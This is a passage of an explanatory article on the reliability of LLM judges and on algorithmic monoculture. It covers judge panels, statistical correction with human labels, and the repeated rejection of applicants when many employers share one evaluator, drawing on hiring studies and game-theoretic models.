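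The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority vote was right on 95.0% of the listings, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three prompts for the same model averaged 89.9%, while one prompt for each of three models averaged 91.8%.

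However, the reference labels favour the panel. Each listing came with a label from the system that had generated it. The researchers accepted that label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of the listings. An expert decided only the rest. A judge that correctly disagreed with both the panel and the original label therefore counted as wrong.

An annotator checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the 400, this implies that the panel was wrong on a further 2.1% of all listings, which would lower its accuracy to about 93%. The panel's lead would vanish only if the best judge were right on about 70% of those listings. That seems unlikely, given how much the judges' errors overlapped, so the lead is probably real but smaller than three points.

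How can two panels with a similar effective number of votes do so differently? The formula uses only how often pairs of judges are wrong together. A majority vote depends on how many items more than half of the judges get wrong, and the same pairwise figures can produce very different majorities. Suppose three judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on eight. The correlation is 0.25 and the panel is worth two votes, but its accuracy depends on where the errors overlap:

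| Overlap of errors | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair shares the same eight questions | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Each pair shares a different eight questions | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The panel makes less than half as many errors as a single judge if both judges in every pair get the same eight questions wrong. But if each pair shares a different eight wrong answers, the panel makes more errors than a single judge, even though the effective number of votes is the same.

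The real panels differed in a similar way. On the product listings, the majority cut the average judge's error rate from 12% to about 5%, or to about 7% after the adjustment. On MNLI it cut the rate only from 32.5% to 28.0%. The task may partly explain this, because the answer is usually explicit in a listing, while the relation between two sentences is often a matter of interpretation. The strength of the best member matters too. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right much more often than the panel, so the weaker judges must often have outvoted it when it was right.

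Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable on the product listings. The annotator rejected none of the 100 labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Kohli's unanimous judges were wrong at three times that rate. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to decide when agreement on a factual claim should no longer count as evidence, and checks the riskiest accepted claims against sources.

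### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer who has human labels for some of the texts can measure the judge's error directly, without knowing its cause. The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, estimates the true average score as

judge's average on the unlabelled texts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled texts

Suppose a judge accepts 78% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. Experts then label another 200 answers, chosen at random, which the judge also assesses:

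| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 140 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 36 |

The judge accepts 160 of the 200 answers (80%) and the experts accept 144 (72%), so the judge's rate is eight points too high. The corrected estimate for the chatbot is 78 − 8 = 70%. The experts' labels alone would give 72%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The correction reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, about the same as using 1.7 times as many labels.

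The correction applies only to the average and doesn't identify which of the judge's 7,800 acceptances were mistakes. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but a student whom the judge wrongly failed keeps the failing grade, even if the school knows exactly how many such students there are.

Correcting a suspected bias without human labels is risky, because the labels are needed to show whether people share the judge's preference. Judges are known to prefer long answers, so a developer might simply adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a set of news summaries where human scores also rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The adjustment helped on another set, where people didn't share the preference for length.

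### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much a judge can add to a set of human labels. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the labels can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − r²)

times as many, however many verdicts the judge adds. In the example above, r² is 0.48 and the limit is 1.9, even though the judge and the experts agreed on 88% of the answers.

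Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed if its verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates. In that case, r² can't exceed one half. The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that the estimate is unbiased and that the labelled texts are a uniform random sample. They prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with judges that give probabilities.

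An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of the 100. If the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, its ten errors must be rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. With this judge, a set of human labels is as useful as a set 1.8 times as large. A judge that accepts everything is also right on 90 answers but saves no labels, so a high rate of agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving.

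In tests on MMLU and on comparisons between chatbots, the possible gain was usually below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, which can happen when judging is easier than answering. The limit depends on the judge's ability relative to the model's, so stronger judges don't remove it if the models under test improve as quickly. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

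### Checking each language and group

A judge's error may differ from one kind of text to another. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are in English, which the judge scores accurately, and half are in Hindi, which it scores 16 points too high. The average error is eight points. Subtracting eight points from every score would make the English result eight points too low and leave the Hindi result eight points too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that lets the judge's rates of true and false acceptances differ between kinds of output.

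Researchers often skip such separate checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 studies that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little available data. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where the judge was least reliable. One team built a judge of conversations in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight studies had no direct check, including one that used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and another that treated an LLM's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages.

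The review recommends validating a judge in every language where people will use it, using human labels for at least a small part of the data and reporting the statistical uncertainty. It also recommends describing how well the human raters know the language and the subject, since a rater may not know the dialect of a text. Knowledge of a language and knowledge of a culture need separate checks. The choice of reference pool also matters, because a correction moves the judge towards the judgments of the people who supplied the labels.

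Checking each language separately takes more labels. In the chatbot example, 200 labels in one language give a standard error of 2.4 points for the judge's measured bias, so an eight-point bias is easy to detect. If the developer spreads the same 200 labels over ten languages, each language has 20 and its standard error rises to about 7.5 points. An eight-point bias in one language could then easily be mistaken for chance.

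## Repeated rejection when many decision-makers share an evaluator

Human labels can correct a judge's average score without correcting its mistakes about individual people. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer or lender can normally try another, but if both use the same evaluator, the second application may fail for the same reason. Some philosophers and computer scientists consider this repeated rejection a separate kind of harm, which an audit of one employer can't detect. Critics reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs, regardless of who chooses. That reply holds for final hiring, but less well for exams with a pass mark or for software that decides which applications a person reads. In the largest study of real hiring data, repeated rejection was more common than expected by chance, but the study can't show how many of the people affected were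 good candidates.

### When an arbitrary rule becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it doesn't serve the manager's own aim of finding good staff. They argue that it still wrongs nobody, because an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. An employer who had promised to use other criteria would be at fault for breaking the promise, and one who rejected people for their race would be at fault for discriminating, but neither would be at fault for being arbitrary.

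But if every employer adopts the shoelace rule, people with other shoelaces lose access to work in general. That is a serious harm, and an arbitrary rule can't provide the justification it needs. Creel and Hellman object to how widely the rule applies, so even a sensible rule might be unjustified if it shut the same people out everywhere. How serious the harm is depends on how much of the market uses the rule and how important the opportunity is.

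Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue in their 2022 paper that being turned down for one job is normal, but people who can't get any job, loan or education can't take part in society as equals. They therefore study rejection by every decision-maker, although they acknowledge that rejection by most may be harmful enough.

Machine learning can easily produce rules like the one about shoelaces, because a model may learn accidental patterns in its training data. Creel and Hellman imagine data in which the few graduates of Williams, a small American college, all happen to be bad employees. A hiring model trained on these data might reject every Williams graduate. A real system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. Patients who came by ambulance were more likely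 to have pneumonia, so the system seemed accurate until people tried it at other hospitals.

Having several vendors may not prevent the problem if they all use the same data. Creel and Hellman point to ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs. Different models trained on it make similar errors because they rely on backgrounds and textures. For example, they may mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Standard fairness checks may not help either, because a hiring model can have the same error rate for every racial group and still misjudge the same few individuals each time they apply.

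### The homogenisation ratio

The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues turns this concern into a hypothesis that researchers can test. If decision-makers' systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, they will fail the same people more often. Inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance, so the researchers compare the observed rate with the rate expected under independence:

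H = (share of people whom all k decision-makers reject) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share of people the first decision-maker rejects, and so on for the others. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three reject 0.5³ = 12.5% of applicants. If their decisions are identical, all three reject 50%, and the ratio is 50 / 12.5 = 4. A ratio of 1 means shared rejection is no more common than it would be if decisions were independent.

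The highest possible ratio depends on the number of employers and how often they reject applicants. If the three employers each reject 90% of applicants, 72.9% of applicants would get three rejections even if the decisions were independent. Identical decisions raise this only to 90%, for a ratio of 1.23. With ten employers who each reject half, identical decisions give a ratio of 512. A market can therefore have a low ratio even when nearly everyone in it gets only rejections, and ratios from different markets are hard to compare.

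A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the evaluators share a fault. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer independently rejects 30% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones. Each employer still rejects half of all applicants, but 18.5% of applicants now get three rejections, and the ratio is about 1.5. The ratio's null model doesn't account for real differences between applicants, which produce the excess here, or for differences in difficulty between questions, which can make two language models fail on the same ones.

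### Shared data and shared models

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on credit records, census data and a data set on law students. They counted wrong predictions as failures, rather than rejected applications. With the census data, for example, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained all three models on the same sample of people in one version, and each on its own sample of the same size in the other.

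Across the three data sets and four types of model, the ratio was generally higher when the models shared a sample, with some exceptions, including in the census data. The models' error rates were nearly the same in both versions, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the effect. The effect appeared mainly at the level of individuals. For racial groups in the census data, the ratio stayed close to 1, so an audit by race would have missed most of the repeated failures.

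The results for foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. In one experiment, models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had learned from a much larger collection.

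The number of shared failures also depended on how the foundation model was adapted. Leaving CLIP unchanged and training only a simple classifier on top of it led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a foundation model for text, although that experiment could compare only groups of people, not individuals. An employer who writes a rubric for an LLM judge also leaves the underlying model unchanged, which makes LLM judging more like the method with more shared failures, but the researchers did not test prompting.

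### Why the same number go without

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, question whether a shared evaluator leaves more people without a job. In their model, each applicant has a true value, and firms see that value plus a random error. An applicant's error is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. Every firm makes offers to the applicants who score above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. There are fewer places than applicants and the firms fill them all, so the same number of people are left out in both cases.

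Independent evaluators give applicants more chances, but when the number of places is fixed, the cutoff rises. Suppose ten firms have 500 places for 1,000 applicants and, for simplicity, scores are random. With one shared score, the firms take the top half, so the cutoff is the 50th percentile. With ten separate scores, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff. For half of the applicants to miss it ten times, the cutoff must be at about the 93rd percentile, since 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. In the earlier example of students' essays, independent graders rescued almost everyone because the pass mark stayed the same.

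Hedden and Raghavan work through a smaller case. Candidates A, B and C apply to two firms, which hire one person each, and Firm 1 chooses first. All rankings are equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C gets no job only when ranked last. This happens in two of the six possible rankings, so C's risk is one third.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. C misses out in these two situations:

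- Firm 1 ranks A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers B to C (three rankings), which makes six combinations.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 prefers A to C (three rankings), which makes another six.

That is 12 combinations out of 36, so C's risk is again one third. The same calculation applies to A and B.

A shared evaluator does change who misses out. In Peng and Garg's model, it is more likely to leave out people whom firms would have hired had they known everyone's true value. It also gives the applicants it favours a better choice of jobs and makes sending many applications less useful, as in Kim and colleagues' simulated hiring market. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that American college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Not everyone therefore has equal access to the second chances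 that polyculture offers.

The argument assumes that firms fill all their jobs. Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared evaluator could cause congestion, in which firms pursue the same candidates and some jobs stay empty. More people then go without a job. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) also cites earlier economic research on such coordination failures.

### Pass marks and first-round screening

The argument doesn't apply when the number of successes can vary. Hedden and Raghavan think lending and college admissions are similar to hiring, because lenders have limited money and colleges have limited places. In film awards, by contrast, every jury can choose the same actor.

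Exams with a pass mark are a more important case, because when a shared LLM judge fails a student by mistake, no one else passes in their place. With independent graders, more of the students who deserve to pass would do so at least once, but whether that helps them depends on the rules for retakes and appeals.

Screening is harder to classify. Many hiring algorithms only decide which applications a recruiter will read. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and recruiters at each employer read half of the applications. If the employers share a screen, all three read applications from the same half of the applicants, and no one reads the rest. If the screens are independent, at least one employer reads applications from 87.5% of the applicants. Recruiters do the same amount of reading in both cases, an average of 1.5 readings per applicant, but independent screens spread it over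 more applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss an unpublished manuscript in which Creel argues that applicants have had a chance at a job only if a human considers them. They disagree, pointing out that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They also think that getting past the screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement or interview practice. They therefore analyse a market in which algorithms rank all the candidates and make all the hiring decisions. They argue that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

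That conclusion doesn't follow for a screen with a fixed cutoff. In Hedden and Raghavan's market, the second firm continues down the same list, so the first firm's runner-up gets the next job. With a fixed cutoff, an applicant just below it fails at every firm, even after the applicants above it have found work. If the firms still fill all their jobs, the same number of people end up without one. But a good applicant whom the screen misjudges never reaches a recruiter who could notice the mistake.

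### Which people and which groups

A shared evaluator could exclude more members of a particular group than separate evaluators would, even if the same number of people go without a job. Hedden and Raghavan examine an intuitive argument for this. Suppose 100 candidates apply to 90 firms that each hire one person. A shared algorithm leaves an entire group of ten jobless only if it ranks them as the bottom ten. It seems far less likely that 90 different algorithms would all rank those ten last.

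However, when firms use different algorithms, a candidate can miss out without being ranked at the bottom. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second is left out if each firm's first choice is a different person. If the rankings are random, any ten people are equally likely to be left out, with or without a shared algorithm. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm has such an extreme bias, only a mixture could exclude a whole group.

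The intuitive argument therefore fails, but we can conclude little from this about weaker biases, which can make a group lose many jobs without losing all of them. Peng and Garg state that their results don't address whether a shared algorithm makes racial or socioeconomic bias more widespread. *Monocultural Biases* concludes that correlated biases in LLMs lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

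The biases of LLM judges are also systematic. Using different models does little to reduce a bias they all share, such as the preference for LLM-written text, but it helps more with biases that differ from model to model.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared algorithm may have one advantage for the groups it disadvantages, because discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) are less optimistic. Outsiders often can't tell which systems share components, and privacy rules make it hard to follow one applicant across several employers. Employers may also have little reason to fix a problem that none of them caused alone.

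### Chances and lotteries

Some critics object to monoculture because it seems to give each person a chance of either 0 or 1, while polyculture gives most people something in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness. They also doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are better qualified than others. Even if it does, a lottery with the wrong odds may be less fair than no lottery. For example, if two people's fair chances of getting a job are 90% and 10%, giving it to the first person is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

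Repeated rejection is harder to justify when candidates are equally qualified. Creel and Hellman describe a pool of 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model selects all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so employers have no reason to prefer either. But if they all choose the first model, none of them will interview Juan.

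Creel and Hellman recommend a random classifier ensemble, an idea from earlier computer-science research. The developer keeps several models of about the same quality and picks one at random for each decision. With the two models in the example and five employers, Juan's chance of five rejections falls from 100% to 1 in 32, or about 3%, while Alice's rises from zero to the same figure. The employers lose nothing, because every decision still comes from one of the best models.

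Randomisation works only if a model is picked separately for each employer. If a vendor picked one model at random and used it for all five employers, either Juan or Alice would still get five rejections. If the number of jobs is fixed, randomisation can't reduce the number of people without one, but it can make it less likely that the same qualified person is rejected every time.

An LLM judge's verdicts can already vary from run to run, but this randomness mainly helps in close cases. If a judge rejects an applicant in 95% of runs, five independent runs will all reject that applicant 77% of the time. Picking at random among different models helps more, but only if some of them would accept the applicant.

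Another worry is that a shared algorithm might reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to changes such as new qualifications or recent work. They also show that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people are rejected each year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Firm 1 hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B is out of work again.

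### Four million real applications

Direct evidence from employers is rare because one employer's records don't show what happened to an applicant elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that supplied screening algorithms to many employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

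Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model, which was not an LLM and did not read résumés, scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, an average of 58.2% per position. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so the researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection.

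They looked for racial disparities with the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators use to decide when a selection process needs scrutiny. A position meets this standard for adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate was 90% of the White one, well within the rule. The results for individual positions were different:

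| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers pooled the positions and found no disparity that would call for scrutiny. But pooling can hide serious problems. For example, an algorithm that recommended only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

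These disparities are a reason to investigate but don't prove illegal discrimination. They also don't show that all the vendor's models disadvantaged the same group, since almost nine in ten positions had no adverse impact on Black applicants by this standard. Some disparities may have gone undetected, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race and the test needs enough people from each group.

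The evidence of repeated rejection is more direct. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. For every number of applications, the rate was significantly higher than the researchers' baseline for independent decisions. Even if every position had rejected half of its applicants, more than the average of 41.8%, and had decided independently, only about 6% of people who applied to four positions and 0.1% of those who applied to ten would have been rejected by all of them.

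The 4% figure has received the most attention, but only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people. The figure for four positions is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 applicants, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. Of all the people in the data, 84% applied to only one position.

In a few cases the repetition was automatic, because 42 of the models served more than one company and gave an applicant the same score at each. More often the models differed but used the same information. The vendor kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. An applicant who played badly therefore couldn't improve the results for almost a year, which weakens Hedden and Raghavan's answer about algorithms that respond to change.

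### How much the shared vendor explains

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The researchers counted résumés with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant. In this data, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to hiring through a central vendor.

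The comparison has a serious weakness because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, while the pymetrics applicants were real people who differed in ability. Those differences would produce some excess even if the evaluators were independent. In the earlier example, each employer rejected 30% of strong applicants and 70% of weak ones. If everyone in that example applied four times, 12.4% would be rejected every time, which is more than the 10% in the pymetrics data.

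With ten applications, the same example predicts only 1.4%, so it can't explain the 4%. A small group of very weak applicants could explain it, as could a small group that the models consistently misjudged. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, which would leave a higher share of unsuccessful applicants among those who reach ten. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their results show that the same people were repeatedly rejected more often than chance predicts, but not how many of them deserved a recommendation.

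The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Every one of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but nobody applies to 495 kinds of job. The researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had originally scored them, an average of 145 models per person. A person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Getting an interview could take more applications, since a recommendation only leads to consideration by a recruiter.

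### What carries over to LLM judges

An LLM screener differs from the pymetrics system in ways that could make repeated rejection more or less common. Each pymetrics client had a model trained on its own staff, while employers that use the same LLM may vary only the instructions and rubrics, which could make their decisions more alike. But applicants can revise a résumé after a rejection, and an LLM may give a different verdict when it reads the same résumé again. The pymetrics models always gave the same score for the same game results.

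The 4% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for LLM judges. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' simulated market, but it has the same limitation as the pymetrics data, since some applicants were unsuitable for the job.

The method applies to LLM screeners better than the numbers do. A researcher could give the same applications to several employers' LLM screeners, each with its own rubric, and count how many applicants they all reject. Human ratings of the applicants would help separate shared mistakes from justified rejections. The researcher would also need to run each application several times, because an LLM's verdicts vary between runs.

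Such a study requires access to the screeners, which vendors rarely give. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring this access, and they recommend checking for disparities at each position. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires a bias audit, but the city's guidance appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers. A pooled audit would probably have missed the disparities in the pymetrics data.

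## Whether a shared evaluator makes decisions worse

A shared evaluator can harm the employers who use it as well as the applicants who are repeatedly rejected. Together, the employers may hire less qualified people than if each had relied on its own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can happen even when the shared evaluator is more accurate than any employer's own judgment. In their examples the loss is small, and a single system that combined many evaluators could in principle avoid it. None of the proofs is specific to LLM judges, and several rest on assumptions that LLM judges probably violate.

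### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but both firms get the same ranking from it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

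In the paper's illustration, the algorithm ranks candidate A first and C second, while Firm 1's evaluator prefers B. The firms hire A and B if only Firm 2 uses the algorithm, but A and C if both use it.

To put numbers on this, one can use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that the paper also uses. The probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ is the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. If φ is 2 for the human evaluators, each of them puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. If φ is 2.15 for the algorithm, it does so 59.5% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

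| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.233 | 1.272 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.230 | 1.241 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose it and get 1.233 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own evaluators. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last less often than a human evaluator does, but when it makes that mistake, both firms miss that person. The best candidate goes without a job 12.9% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when they rank separately.

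In this example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own evaluator, and above it, both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm.

The general proof needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is still better on average than the second. A firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the one its rival has just used.
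- **Preference for weaker competition:** a firm that hires second gets a better candidate, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

Suppose the algorithm starts out only as accurate as a human evaluator and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own human evaluator, because an independent ranking is more useful than a repeat of the rival's. At some level of accuracy, the two options become equally good. But a firm with a human evaluator does worse against a rival with the algorithm than against a rival with a human evaluator, so at that level two firms with the algorithm do worse than two firms with human evaluators. If the algorithm then improves slightly, it becomes each firm's better choice, even though both firms would do better if they both used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox,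 in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but they fail for some kinds of error in candidates' scores. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, sharing a ranking makes no difference. If they follow a Laplace distribution and there are 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

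### How much firms can lose

In an example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also show that if some workers cost more than they produce, sharing the algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that if no candidate has a negative value and firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, the people they hire are worth at least half as much as under the best possible combination of choices. (Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper, is a different person.) The worst case involves two valuable candidates among a great many worthless ones. One available ranking always puts the best candidate first but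 orders everyone else at random. Each firm prefers this ranking in the hope of hiring first, but only the firm that hires first is likely to get a valuable candidate.

The limit assumes that each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues relax this because evaluators, including LLMs, can be biased. If the right order is only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the best possible total can exceed the actual one by a factor of up to

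1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

The factor is 2 if the judge has no bias, and 5 if the wrong order is twice as likely as the right one. A judge that prefers LLM-written text could easily make the wrong order more likely when the better of two applicants writes without an LLM. The actual loss may be far smaller than these upper limits, but the limits are less reassuring the more biased the judge is.

Firms can also lose by pursuing the same people at the same time. In the models above, a firm whose first choice has been hired takes the next candidate. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) instead models firms that use the same scores and decide simultaneously whom to interview. Suppose a candidate with a 90% chance of passing has interviews at three firms, and the results are the same at all three. Each firm then has a 30% chance of hiring that person. A firm would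 do better to interview someone with a 50% chance of passing whom no other firm is interviewing.

If the firms all interview the top scorers, most of their interviews are wasted. With ten firms and very few interviews each, interviewing different candidates would fill almost ten times as many jobs. Baek and colleagues find that self-interested firms would do this if they knew how many rivals were interviewing each candidate. Firms usually can't learn this from their own records, because even a simple comparison would require hundreds of cases, so the hiring platform would have to provide that information.

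### Why many noisy evaluators can choose well

Separate evaluators can have a much larger informational advantage when there are many firms. In the market that Peng and Garg analyse, an applicant with separate scores gets a job if the highest score exceeds the common cutoff. With enough scores, the highest can be a good guide to ability, although selecting on it seems to reward luck.

Suppose Alice is worth 0.3 points more than Bob, and each score is off by a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5. If each has one score, Bob's is higher about 25% of the time. If each has ten scores, Bob's highest exceeds Alice's only about 1% of the time, because both highest scores probably contain an error close to +0.5. As the number of firms with separate evaluators grows, the firms together select almost exactly the best applicants, even though they don't share scores. A shared evaluator gives each applicant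 only one score, so adding firms doesn't correct its mistakes. With enough firms, separate evaluators therefore lead to better selections even if each is much less accurate than the shared one.

Using more evaluators improves selection only if very large errors are rare. Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that the result reverses if the errors have a long tail, meaning that an evaluator occasionally overrates someone enormously. The highest of many scores then mostly shows who received such an error. As the number of evaluators grows, all applicants become equally likely to get a place, whatever their ability.

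Separate evaluators also select less well if some people send many more applications than others, because a weaker applicant who sends twenty has more chances at a lucky score and can displace a stronger one who sends three.

Applicants may still prefer monoculture because, in this model, anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take the job they like best. Peng and Garg also found better matches under monoculture in simulations where applicants tended to want the same firms. Hedden and Raghavan add that people with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay.

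Under monoculture, some good applicants have a better chance of getting their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job. Whether they should prefer it depends on how much they fear unemployment.

### When an evaluator stops learning

All of this concerns a single round of hiring. Over many rounds, evaluators can learn from results, but a shared evaluator may learn too little. Hedden and Raghavan consider this risk perhaps the best objection to monoculture. Suppose the first few recruiters on a platform like LinkedIn scroll past a good candidate's profile. The platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile, so it never collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. An evaluator can misjudge a whole type of candidate in the same way. If it keeps choosing people with familiar backgrounds, it gets little evidence about anyone else.

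Hedden and Raghavan model this as a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each person plays the machine with the better average in the results they can see. Under monoculture, people see the results of all earlier plays. Under polyculture, they belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a few initial plays that everyone sees. If the better machine has an unlucky start, people may abandon it, and then they get no new results from it to correct the error.

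Separate groups give the better machine more chances. If each of five groups independently had a 20% chance of abandoning it, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, someone with access to all the records would identify the better machine more often with separate groups than with a monoculture. However, a group that has abandoned the better machine benefits only if it learns of the others' results.

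Hiring differs from slot machines because two firms can't employ the same person at once. Some firms have to hire people lower on the list, which produces evidence about those people. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture still led to better hires and left fewer candidates misjudged. The simulations assume that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, but real employers rarely learn this.

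A shared system could also explore on purpose. Some algorithms give a bonus to options with little data, and Hedden and Raghavan cite a study with hiring data from a Fortune 500 company in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group. An employer who takes a chance on an unfamiliar candidate bears the risk, however, while later employers get much of the benefit. Still, large platforms already experiment with what they show, and some users ignore recommendations, so a monoculture may explore more than the simple model implies.

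### Combining many evaluators in one system

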